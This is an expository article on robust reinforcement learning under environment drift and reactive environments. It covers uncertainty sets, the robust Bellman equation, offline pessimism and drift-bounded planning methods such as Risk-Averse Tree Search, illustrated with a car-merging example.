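# When the deployment environment drifts or reacts: cautious agents whose uncertainty set was fixed during training

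## Uncertainty sets fixed before deployment and the guarantee they give

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards how to act over many steps. They usually learn before deployment, in a simulator or from recorded data, and the environment they meet afterwards differs somewhat from the one they learned in. In robust reinforcement learning, the designer therefore specifies a set of possible environments, called the uncertainty set, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case performance across the set. This guarantees a minimum level of performance as long as the real environment belongs to the set. But the set stays fixed after deployment while the environment changes. Traffic grows, machines wear, and people who deal with an agent every day learn its habits and adjust their own.

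The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a next state. The transition kernel, written $P$, is the rule giving the probability of each next state for each state and action. A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Discounting multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less and an endless stream of them has a finite sum. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards, and $R(\pi,P)$ is the same quantity for the whole run. If the kernel is known, the best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation:

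$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is thus the immediate reward from taking the best available action plus the average discounted value of the next state.

For example, suppose a car has to join a busy road. At each merge, it can wait for a gap or take a detour. Waiting earns a reward of 1, or 0 if another driver cuts in, which happens with probability $q$. The detour always earns 0.6. The next state records whether someone cut in, so $q$ is an entry of the transition kernel. Either way, the car drives on to another merge like the last. Waiting therefore earns $1-q$ per merge on average, which beats the detour when $q$ is below 0.4. The designers do not know $q$, but a pilot study puts it between 0.1 and 0.3.

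That interval is an uncertainty set, the set of kernels (and sometimes rewards) that a robust agent plans against; some papers call it an ambiguity set. A robust policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P)$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary, by custom called "Nature", then picks the kernel in the set that is worst for that policy and keeps it for the whole run (kernels that vary over time need separate treatment). For the car, the worst kernel has $q=0.3$. Waiting is then worth 0.7, the detour 0.6, and the cautious car waits.

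### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

The car's problem is trivial because it has one unknown number and one kind of state. In general, planning against a set of kernels can be far harder than planning against a single one. Grand-Clément shows that for a set of arbitrary shape, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as problems grow. The best policy may also need memory. In one example, the set contains only two kernels, and a single observed transition reveals which one applies. A policy that remembers this transition collects the full reward from then on, while the best memoryless policy is guaranteed only half.

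The usual remedy is to assume that the set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, nature may choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each state, or, under a stricter version of the assumption, separately for each state and action. The stricter version yields the robust Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

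Here $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows for that state and action. The equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a minimum over these distributions. It works because distributions chosen separately for each state and action always combine into a kernel in the uncertainty set. Without this property, the combined kernel may lie outside the set, and the solution is then only a lower bound on the true worst case.

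The equation can be solved as in ordinary planning, by starting from any guess at the values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. The best policy can then be a fixed choice of action in each state. If nature instead chooses once per state, for all actions jointly, the agent may have to randomise. In a two-state example of Grand-Clément's, one parameter helps one action and hurts the other, and the optimal policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73. For the car, the robust equation reduces to $v=\max(0.7,\,0.6)+\gamma v$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives a worst-case value of 7 for waiting at every merge, against 6 for always taking the detour.

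Rectangularity can make an uncertainty set less realistic. Suppose the car uses two ramps, and the evening rush makes cutting in more common on one and rarer on the other. A set that includes this link contains no kernel in which both ramps are at their worst. A rectangular set leaves out the link, so the car plans for an evening that cannot occur. The extra kernels either lower the worst-case value or leave it unchanged, though they have some use if the designer is wrong about the link.

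### Where the sets come from

The most principled source of an uncertainty set is a confidence region. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes the usual way to estimate a kernel, which is to count the recorded visits to each state and action and take the share that led to each next state. The designer then includes every kernel within some distance of the estimate, and can use a smaller distance where there are many observations. Suppose the car's pilot recorded 185 merges and saw 37 cut-ins, a frequency of 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a probability of at least 95% that the true $q$ is within 0.1 of that frequency, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3.

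Often the designer simply chooses a radius. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took agents already trained on simulated robots and had them replan at run time, assuming each next state could be shifted by up to a set radius in the direction that most lowered the predicted value. They then tested the agents on altered robots. When they changed the torso mass of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a larger radius helped at first, results were stable between 0.045 and 0.075, and performance fell at 0.12. These tests showed which radii worked, but a designer who cannot test in the deployment environment has to guess how large a change to allow for.

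A third source is an ensemble of models learned from the same data. Disagreement among the models indicates where the data don't determine the kernel. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier algorithms that use an ensemble to approximate the uncertainty set. In the paper's example, a choice between two gambles with data on only one, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for the gamble without data. Such an ensemble is useful for measuring ignorance about the training environment, but it is a weaker guide to later change because all the models share the same data. Ten models fitted to data from the car's pilot would all put $q$ near 0.2, and their agreement would carry no information about next year's traffic.

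### Pessimism in offline learning is the same idea

Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed record, with no further trials. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as applications that call for it, because people are part of the environment there and an agent's experiments could harm them. The danger is that an agent picks an action that looks good only because its few recorded instances were lucky. To guard against this, a pessimistic algorithm subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated value, and the penalty grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online learning, where an agent deliberately overrates uncertain actions so that it will try them, which an offline agent cannot do. In Chi and colleagues'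 version of the pessimistic algorithm, the main part of the penalty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations.

Jiang and Xie explain the principle using a problem with a single state and several actions, the same structure as the merge. For each action, the agent computes an interval that should contain the true average reward, and it takes the action whose interval has the highest lower end. The interval for waiting is 0.7 to 0.9 and the detour's reward is exactly 0.6, so the pessimistic car waits. If the intervals are valid, the loss relative to the truly best action is at most the distance between that action's true reward and the lower end of its interval, however bad the estimates for other actions are.

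Ni and colleagues derive formal connections between subtracting a penalty and planning against a set. Many offline methods build their estimates only from recorded actions. This amounts to robust planning against a set in which any unrecorded action may bring the lowest possible reward and lead to a state that yields it forever. Other methods admit all models within a given statistical distance of the fitted one. Uncertainty penalties correspond to a softer problem, in which an adversary choosing the model may move away from the reference model but is penalized more as the distance grows. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) starts directly from the robust problem and notes that such planning gives less weight to actions whose long-run consequences are very sensitive to errors in the transition kernel.

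Pessimism can make an agent miss better options, as the two gambles show. One gives a reward half the time, and the data don't cover the other. With a large enough penalty, the agent takes the known gamble forever, even if the unknown one is better. Ni and colleagues compared this agent with a Bayesian one, which maximises its average reward over the plausible models and may change its behaviour as it observes results. The Bayesian agent tried the unknown gamble briefly. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when that gamble was poor and clearly better when it was good. A policy that avoids whatever its data don't cover also never gathers the evidence that would correct its uncertainty set.

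### What containment does

The guarantee of a robust policy takes one line. If $P_0$ is the real kernel, then

$$R(\pi,P_0)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P)\qquad\text{whenever } P_0\in\mathcal P$$

The proof uses only the fact that the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. The inequality therefore holds for good and bad policies and for sets of any shape, and optimisation only makes the lower bound as high as possible. The guarantee depends on the condition on the right, that the deployment environment lies in the uncertainty set, an assumption called containment here. Offline methods rely on a similar condition. In a method that Jiang and Xie describe, the agent takes the lowest value over all value functions consistent with the data, and the result is a valid lower bound as long as the true value function is among the candidates.

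If the uncertainty set is a confidence region, the policy achieves at least its worst-case return with a probability no smaller than the probability that the set contains the true kernel. Grand-Clément states this result as an exercise. For the car, that probability is 95%. The exercise assumes that the observations come from one true kernel that stays constant, so the 95% accounts for the risk that the pilot recorded an unusual run of merges, but not for the risk that the road is different a year later.

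More data does not reduce that second risk, and in one respect makes it worse. A pilot a hundred times as long, with the same frequency of cut-ins, would narrow the interval to between 0.19 and 0.21 and raise the floor from 0.7 to 0.79. If $q$ later rose to 0.25, the new kernel would still be in the short pilot's set but not in the long pilot's, so the floor of 0.7 would still hold and the floor of 0.79 would not.

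Outside the uncertainty set, the inequality gives no bound, and how much the agent loses depends on the problem. At $q=0.35$, waiting earns 0.65 on average, which is below the guaranteed 0.7 but still better than the detour. Above $q=0.4$, the detour is better. At $q=0.5$, for example, the car earns 0.5 per merge by waiting and would earn 0.6 by taking the detour, but it keeps waiting because its fixed policy does not adjust to the change in $q$.

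### Drift and response

There are two ways for $q$ to reach 0.5. One is drift, which is change in the environment that would have happened whatever policy the agent followed. For example, a housing estate opens further up the road, traffic thickens, and drivers cut in more often on everyone who waits at the merge. The road would stay just as crowded if the car switched to the detour.

A response is change that the agent's policy causes, usually because other agents adapt to it. Suppose the traffic stays the same, but regular commuters notice that this car always waits rather than contesting a gap. More of them learn that they can safely cut in front of it, and $q$ climbs to 0.5 for this car but stays the same for others. The kernel now depends on the policy as well as on the action taken at any one merge. If the car waited less predictably, commuters would have less reason to expect a gap,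 and $q$ might fall again. Patients, customers and pupils can adapt to an agent similarly.

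## Changes that a fixed set already covers, and changes it does not

Containment allows the kernel to change over time, as long as it stays in the uncertainty set. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 in July and 0.3 in January. Both values lie in the car's interval, so waiting earns at least 0.7 on average at every merge, and the floor of 7 for the whole run holds even though no single kernel describes the year. It is less obvious that the floor holds in larger problems, where a kernel that changes at the right moments might move the agent from one bad state to the next.

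### Kernels that vary within the set

Grand-Clément lets nature pick a new kernel from the set at every step and distinguishes three timings. Nature may choose after seeing the current state and the agent's action, after seeing the state but not the action, or before seeing either. In all three cases, its choice can also depend on all earlier states and actions.

The main theorem concerns the second timing. Let $\mathcal P$ be rectangular by state and compact (closed and bounded), and let $\kappa$ stand for any rule by which nature picks from $\mathcal P$ at each step. Then for every policy $\pi$ that looks only at the current state,

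$$\inf_{\kappa} R(\pi,\kappa)\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P)$$

Varying the kernel over time therefore does not make the worst case any worse. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, then the same memoryless policy is optimal against both fixed and varying kernels, even when the agent can use memory. For sets that are rectangular by state and action, this holds without convexity, and even if nature sees the action before choosing the kernel.

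The result is about twenty years old. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* states it for infinite discounted runs and adds that, in finite runs, the gap between the two worst cases shrinks geometrically as the run gets longer. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) credits the version for memoryless policies to the 2005 publication of Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002).

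The proof treats nature as a second decision-maker. Once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its actions in each state are the next-state distributions available there, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Rectangularity ensures that nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. This process has an optimal policy that makes the same choice on every visit to a state, and such a policy is a fixed kernel in $\mathcal P$.

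The argument also works from the agent's side. Let $v$ solve the robust Bellman equation and let the agent follow the policy that attains it. Whatever kernel nature picks at step $t$,

$$\mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma v(s_{t+1})\mid \text{history}\big]\ \ge\ v(s_t)$$

because $v(s_t)$ already assumes the worst distribution available there. Chaining these inequalities from the first step onwards shows that the expected total is at least $v(s_0)$, and no link in the chain requires tomorrow's kernel to match today's.

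The theorem does not help in choosing the set. Nilim and El Ghaoui note that accurate confidence sets are much easier to build for a fixed kernel than for a varying one. They build their set on the assumption that the kernel is fixed, then plan against kernels that vary within that set. The car's interval likewise depends on the assumption that $q$ is constant. The theorem allows $q$ to vary between 0.1 and 0.3, but gives no reason to expect it to stay in that range.

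### Responses within the set

A robust policy can also withstand an environment that reacts to it, because the max-min problem already includes an adversary who responds to the policy. Iyengar describes this adversary as observing the policy and then choosing the worst probabilities for it. At the merge, the designers likewise deploy the car first, and commuters then watch it and adapt.

Write $P(\pi)$ for the kernel that results once the environment has responded to $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the robust policy. If $P(\pi)\in\mathcal P$ for every $\pi$, then

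$$R(\pi,P(\pi))\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{for every }\pi,$$

$$\text{and hence}\quad R(\pi^*,P(\pi^*))\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

The first line is the containment inequality with $P(\pi)$ in place of $P_0$, and the second applies it to the robust policy. The proof needs no model of how people respond, and it works for sets of any shape. If commuters learn how the car behaves but never raise $q$ above 0.3, the floor of 0.7 per merge still holds.

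Real commuters would learn over weeks, so their response is a sequence of kernels. The theorem on varying kernels also applies here, because nature's rule may depend on the history and can therefore represent drivers who remember how often the car has waited. For a rectangular set, the floor holds throughout the learning period as long as the kernel in force after every possible history belongs to the set.

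This is only a floor, and a policy that accounted for the response could do better. Suppose commuters cut in with probability 0.3 on a car that always waits, but with probability 0.1 on a car that waits at random half the time, both within the interval. The random car earns $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6=0.75$ per merge, against 0.7 for the car that always waits. The max-min calculation evaluates both policies at $q=0.3$, where the random one earns only 0.65, so it selects always waiting, even though that earns less given how commuters respond.

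### Sets for which varying and fixed kernels differ

Without rectangularity, a set can be safe against every fixed kernel but unsafe against a changing one. In the two-ramp example, suppose the car alternates between ramps, and the rush makes $q$ equal to 0.3 on one ramp and 0.1 on the other. If the busy ramp stays the same, the car's reward alternates between 0.7 and 0.9, for a discounted total of at least 7.95 with $\gamma=0.9$. If the rush can move between ramps, it may always be on the ramp the car is using, which lowers the worst-case total to 7. If the detour gave a reward of 0.75 per merge, or 7.5 in total, always waiting would be better than the detour when the busy ramp is fixed, but worse in the worst case when the rush can move.

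Grand-Clément proves the general result that if nature sees the current state before choosing, any set has the same worst cases against varying kernels as its rectangular extension, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. A link between ramps therefore narrows the worst case only while the kernel stays fixed. A designer who expects drift has less reason to object that rectangular sets include impossible combinations, since a varying kernel can produce the parts of such a combination at different times.

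If nature must choose before seeing the state, the link still limits its choices somewhat, but the best policy may have to change over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples with two linked kernels, the best memoryless policy guarantees 3/10, while a policy that randomises differently at the first step guarantees 5/16.

Lack of convexity causes a different problem. The set in the earlier two-kernel example, where remembering the first transition helps the agent, is rectangular by state but not convex. If nature can switch kernels, the first transition gives no information about later ones, and a policy that commits to an action based on it may receive no reward afterwards. The agent can then guarantee at most half the reward, by choosing between the two actions with equal probability every time.

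Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, show when an agent can rely on learning to be robust. A policy is robust-optimal for long-run average reward if its expected regret grows more slowly than time, uniformly over the set. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best achievable under the actual kernel. The result holds for a set of any shape, but it requires the kernel to stay the same for the entire run. An agent can therefore lose this guarantee if the kernel drifts, even within the set.

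### Changes outside the set

The simplest uncovered change is to a kernel of the expected kind that lies too far from the estimate, such as $q=0.5$. A larger radius would have included it. The set also fails to contain the new environment if it treats the detour's reward as known and congestion changes that reward to 0.3.

Outcomes with zero estimated probability are harder, because whether a larger radius helps depends on how the designer measures distance. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

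$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p(j)\log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are distributions over next states. It is infinite if $p$ gives any probability to an outcome that $q$ rules out. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe sets that use it in either direction. One contains every $p$ with $D(p\|\hat p)$ below a threshold, where $\hat p$ is a reference distribution, and they require $\hat p$ to give every outcome some probability. If a designer plugs in raw frequencies instead, an outcome that never occurred in the data stays impossible at any finite radius. Suppose no one hit the car in the pilot's 185 merges. Then no kernel in such a set includes a collision.

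The other set contains every $p$ with $D(\hat p\|p)$ below the radius, including some that give unseen outcomes positive probability. Giving an unseen outcome probability $\varepsilon$ and shrinking the rest in proportion produces a divergence of $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, so a radius of 0.02 allows a probability of up to about 2% for a collision that never appeared in the data. Two sets built from the same data with the same radius can therefore differ in whether they allow any chance of a collision.

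Neither set covers new states. If the car's model has no state for a closed road, increasing the radius will not add one. New behaviour by other people is less of a problem if it leads only to states already in the model. If drivers invent a new way of cutting in, only $q$ changes, and the floor still holds if the new value is in the interval. If the car itself gains a new option, such as a second detour, the old policy's floor still holds as long as the existing transitions and rewards stay the same, although the old policy may no longer be the best one.

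The last kind of change can occur even if every person follows the same rule throughout. Suppose drivers cut in with probability 0.5 if they have previously seen the car wait, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. In the pilot, a quarter of the drivers had seen it wait, so the average was $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.1=0.2$. A year later almost everyone has, and $q$ is close to 0.5. The state omits the drivers' memory, so the pilot measured an average over drivers with different memories, and deployment then changed the mix. This omission is harmless if the set is rectangular and contains the kernel for each possible memory, here both 0.1 and 0.5. A confidence interval around the average of 0.2 need not contain these values, however much data the pilot collects.

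### The cost of a larger set

Enlarging the set to contain whatever might happen protects the agent if the environment changes, but can lower its reward if it doesn't. At the merge, this means letting $q$ range from 0 to 1. The floor for waiting is then 0, because every driver might cut in every time, so the car always takes the detour and is guaranteed 6 over the run whatever the other drivers do. But if $q$ is still 0.2, waiting would have earned 8, so the car gives up a quarter of the achievable reward to protect against a change that has not happened.

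Enlarging a set never raises a floor, and a simple bound limits how far it can lower one. Suppose nature may shift up to a share $\rho$ of the probability at each step from better next states to worse ones, and let $\Delta$ be the largest gap, under the estimated kernel, between the best and worst values of $r+\gamma v$ that can follow an action. The floor of a given policy then lies at most

$$\frac{\rho\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

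below its value under the estimated kernel. For the waiting car, $\Delta=1$ and the loss is the full $10\rho$. The pilot's radius of 0.1 lowers the floor from 8 to 7, and at 0.2 waiting and the detour are level. Because of the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, widening the set costs most in problems where the agent has to look far ahead.

In the extreme case the set contains every distribution over next states, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

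$$v(s)=\max_a\min_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

The agent plans as if the worst conceivable next state were certain. Only actions whose results barely depend on the kernel keep their value, and some problems have no such actions. If the detour might also earn no reward, both of the car's options have a worst-case value of 0, and the max-min criterion no longer ranks one above the other.

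Excess width also hurt performance in simulation, as with Herremans and colleagues' one-legged robot. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, attribute part of the conservatism to rectangularity, which lets transitions in each state vary independently. They instead built sets in which every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few uncertain factors, which links the variation across states. In two numerical examples, the resulting policy did better than one planned against a state-rectangular set, in the worst case, under the estimated kernel and in empirical tests.

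Grand-Clément's later notes complicate that explanation. If rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, and each factor can vary independently, then every memoryless policy has the same worst-case value over such a set as over its rectangular extension. Ruling out bad combinations across states therefore does not improve the worst case of any memoryless policy in this model. The gains more likely came from the range of distributions that each set allowed within a single state, which suggests that a designer should first consider which distributions are plausible in each state.

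Another way to limit the loss from caution is to allow large departures, but only a few. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément also covers, the kernel may differ from its estimate at most $k$ times. Suppose $q$ is 0.2 except at two merges, where it may be anything up to 1. In the worst case these are the first two merges, and waiting is still worth $8-0.8\times(1+0.9)=6.48$, more than the detour. With three departures, waiting is worth 5.83, slightly less than the detour. The model suits rare shocks such as an accident upstream, but not commuters who have learned how the car behaves, because they depart from the old kernel every day and exceed any fixed $k$. For slow, lasting change, a designer who knows how fast $q$ can move can start with a narrow set and widen it over time.

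## Planning when drift has a known maximum speed

Suppose the car's designers know from past traffic counts that $q$ never moves by more than 0.05 a month. The upper bound on $q$ from the pilot was 0.3, so after $m$ months $q$ is at most $0.3+0.05m$, and waiting earns at least $0.7-0.05m$ per merge. This minimum falls to the detour's reward of 0.6 at month 2, when the cautious car no longer prefers to wait.

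If the true $q$ starts at 0.2 and rises at the full 0.05 a month, waiting remains the better choice until month 4. The car switches two months early because the pilot's margin of error, 0.1, equals two months of drift. By switching early, it loses 0.1 per merge at month 2, and the loss shrinks to zero by month 4. A car that never widened its interval would keep waiting after month 4, at a growing loss. But if $q$ stayed at 0.2, the car that widened its interval would lose 0.2 per merge for as long as it took the detour.

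### A speed limit on the kernel

Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general planning method. Their nonstationary Markov decision process has a separate kernel $p_t$ and reward $r_t$ for each time $t$. Both must be Lipschitz in time, meaning that the change between two dates is at most a constant times the time between them:

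$$W_1\big(p_t(\cdot\mid s,a),\,p_{t'}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\le L_p|t-t'|,\qquad |r_t(s,a,s')-r_{t'}(s,a,s')|\le L_r|t-t'|$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If the merge's two next states are one unit apart, $W_1$ is the change in $q$, and $L_p$ is 0.05 per month. The measure suits physical drift because a wheel that slips slightly further counts as a small change. It also lets some probability move to outcomes that never appeared in the data, whereas a Kullback–Leibler set built around raw frequencies may rule those outcomes out.

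The agent knows the current kernel and reward, which the paper calls a snapshot, but not how they will evolve. Under the speed limit, each kernel lies within $L_p$ of the one before. Planning against every such sequence is hard because nature's choice at one step restricts its choices at the next. Lecarpentier and Rachelson therefore relax the problem by letting nature pick, for each future time $t$, any kernel within $L_p|t-t_0|$ of the snapshot taken at $t_0$, whatever it picked before.

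The relaxed set includes some impossible sequences. With a snapshot of $q=0.2$, it allows $q$ to be 0.1 at month 2 and 0.35 at month 3, a jump of 0.25 that exceeds the limit. The extra sequences can only lower the worst-case value, so the floor stays valid. At the merge they leave it unchanged, because the worst sequence is a steady rise that stays within the limit.

### Risk-Averse Tree Search

The planning algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), looks ahead from the current state. It builds a tree in which each state branches into the available actions and each action branches into the possible next states, down to a depth $d_{\max}$. It then works backwards from the leaves. At a state, the max node, it takes the value of the best action. At an action, the min node, it takes the worst kernel $p$ and expected reward $R$ in the set $\Delta^t_{t_0}$ allowed at that time:

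$$V(s,t,a)=\min_{(p,R)\in\Delta^t_{t_0}}\Big[R+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s',t+1)\Big]$$

At the root of the tree, no time has passed, so the uncertainty set contains only the snapshot. The agent takes the best action there, receives a new snapshot in the next state and builds a new tree.

For the worst case at a min node, Lecarpentier and Rachelson give a formula. The expected reward falls by $(L_p+L_r)|t-t_0|$, and the kernel becomes

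$$\hat p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{t_0}+\lambda\,p_{\text{sat}},\qquad \lambda=\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{L_p|t-t_0|}{W_1(p_{\text{sat}},p_{t_0})}\Big\}$$

where $p_{\text{sat}}$ makes the lowest-valued next state certain. At the merge, that state is a cut-in, at a distance of 0.8 from a snapshot with $q=0.2$. Two months later $\lambda$ is $0.1/0.8$, and the formula gives $q=0.3$, as it should.

With more than two next states, the formula can miss the worst case. Suppose the snapshot always leads to a state worth 1, while a state one unit away is worth 0 and a state ten units away is worth $-0.1$. With a radius of 1, nature could move all the probability to the nearer state, for a value of 0. The formula moves only a tenth of the probability, to the farther state, for a value of 0.89. A planner that needs a guaranteed lower bound has to solve the minimisation exactly, which takes a linear program at each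 min node.

Unless the leaves are terminal states, the algorithm also needs to estimate the return beyond them. The paper suggests simulating some fixed policy in the snapshot and subtracting $|t-t_0|(L_p+L_r)/(1-\gamma)$ from the result to allow for possible drift. An error of $\delta$ at the leaves becomes at most $\gamma^{d_{\max}}\delta$ at the root. This bound shrinks slowly with search depth when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and six steps of search, about 53% of the error can remain.

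The subtraction for drift can be too small. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks for good, and the working and broken states are one unit apart. If the chance of breaking rises from 0 to 0.01 per step, the machine's value at $\gamma=0.9$ falls from 10 to about 9.17, but the formula subtracts only 0.1. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) explicitly assumes a condition that the formula lacks, a bound on how steeply values differ between neighbouring states, to convert drift in the kernel into a change in value. In the machine example, the values of the working and broken states differ by 10 over one unit.

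The computation needed for the search grows as $(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|)^{d_{\max}}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Each extra step of look-ahead can therefore multiply the computation by the number of state–action pairs.

### The slippery bridge

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid. The agent starts on a bridge with a goal at each end, worth 1, and holes along the sides, worth $-1$. The right-hand goal is closer, so it is worth more under the discount factor of 0.9. At first every move succeeds. As time passes, an agent moving left or right becomes more likely to slip up or down, until the slip probability reaches 0.45. The experimenters chose whether this happened on the left side, the right side or equally on both. RATS searched six steps ahead, far enough for every leaf to be terminal, so the weakness in the leaf estimate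 did not affect this test.

They compared it with two planners based on dynamic programming. One replanned at every step as if the environment would stop changing. The other was given the bridge's future changes in advance. The table gives Lecarpentier and Rachelson's average returns, with the average over the worst 5% of episodes (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR) in brackets.

| Side that becomes slippery | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knows the drift |
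|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.026 (−0.81) | 0.48 (−0.90) | 0.47 (−0.90) |
| Both equally | −0.032 (−0.81) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.077 (−0.81) |
| Right | 0.67 (0.095) | −0.78 (−0.90) | 0.66 (−0.033) |

RATS always set off to the left, towards the farther goal, because the right-hand route would be dangerous if it turned slippery. The snapshot planner always set off to the right, because the first snapshot showed no danger there. It scored about 0.5 more than RATS when only the left side deteriorated and 1.45 less when only the right side did. RATS thus gave up a good result under one kind of drift to avoid a terrible one under another. The small leads over the informed planner in average return must be sampling noise, because the informed planner maximises that average. The 5% figures are also rough, because each planner ran only 96 episodes and each figure therefore averages about five episodes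 at most.

Later tests suggest that how much this caution helps depends heavily on the task. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six planning and learning algorithms on standard problems with changing dynamics. On FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, RATS scored 0.71 under continuous change, while AlphaZero, which plans with a learned value estimate, scored 0.25. On their version of the bridge, RATS scored 0.36 and AlphaZero scored between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on whether the agents were told of each change. RATS also did far worse than AlphaZero on CliffWalking, where every step carries a penalty, so a long safe route accumulates a large one.

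### An adversary that has to move gradually

The relaxation in RATS forgets where nature was a moment ago. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, keep track of it. They describe the kernel by a few physical parameters $\psi$, such as a robot's masses, and let an adversary change them by at most $L$ per step. The current parameters become part of the state, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

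$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s',\psi+b)\big]$$

where $b$ is the adversary's move and the next state $s'$ follows the kernel with parameters $\psi+b$. Repeated application converges if the agent can observe $\psi$. If it cannot, convergence has no guarantee, and there may be no optimal policy that depends on the current state alone.

In the two-ramp example, an unrestricted adversary always puts the rush on whichever ramp the car is using. If the adversary's drift speed is limited, it cannot move the rush to the other ramp between one merge and the next, so the car's worst-case reward rises. For a rectangular set in which the adversary can start anywhere, the limit does not change the worst case, because some fixed kernel is as bad as any varying one.

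Zouitine and colleagues trained agents on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. They set the speed limit at $L=0.001$ per step, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They scaled scores so that TD3, an ordinary learning algorithm, got 0 and M2TD3, a robust one trained against an adversary with no speed limit, got 1. Against a trained adversary under the speed limit, M2TD3 retrained with the limit averaged 2.9 without observing the parameters and 3.07 when it observed them. The benefit depended on the base algorithm. The limit raised the score of RARL, another robust method, from $-0.08$ to 1.46, but simply training on randomly drawn parameters gave 1.47.

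The gain is smaller when the parameters stay fixed at their worst values, where the retrained M2TD3 averaged 1.02, level with the original. That average includes a large loss on the four-legged Ant, where it scored $-0.06$ against the original's 1. The researchers also tested their agents under changes of up to 0.1 per step, a hundred times the training limit, and these agents still did better than conventionally trained ones. But those changes were random, so the test provides little evidence about performance against an adversary that exploits the extra speed.

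The paper also bounds how fast a policy's worst-case return can change. The kernel contributes $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)^2$ per step, where $L_P$ limits the total change in next-state probabilities. For the machine that may break, this allows a change of up to 1.8, and the actual fall is 0.83. *TCRL* (2026) uses a related restriction in training with safety constraints. Its adversary may attack more strongly as an attack continues, but cannot change direction abruptly.

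### Getting the snapshot and the speed limit

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act as You Learn*, argue that an agent rarely knows the current kernel after a change. They altered how slippery three grid worlds were and gave RATS either the true model or the old one. When the chance of moving as intended on CliffWalking fell from 0.7 to 0.4, RATS earned 0.65 with the true model and 0.08 with the old one. When the surface stopped being slippery, it earned 0.75 with the true model and 0 with the old one. After some of the milder changes, RATS did as well or better with the old model.

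Their alternative is told that something has changed, but not what. It learns the new kernel from experience, planning for the worst case where its model is still uncertain and for the average case elsewhere. It beat a version of RATS that was given the true model in 16 of 18 settings. Part of that margin arose because the experimenters limited RATS to three steps of look-ahead, since deeper searches took hours per decision.

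The snapshot at the merge takes time to collect. A single car that merges twice each working day needs more than four months to complete the pilot's 185 merges, and $q$ could move by 0.2 in that time, twice the pilot's margin of error. A fleet could gather the same data in days. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) addresses this problem for robust decisions outside reinforcement learning. It assumes a known limit on how far each past distribution may lie from the next one, for example a limit that grows linearly with the age of the data.

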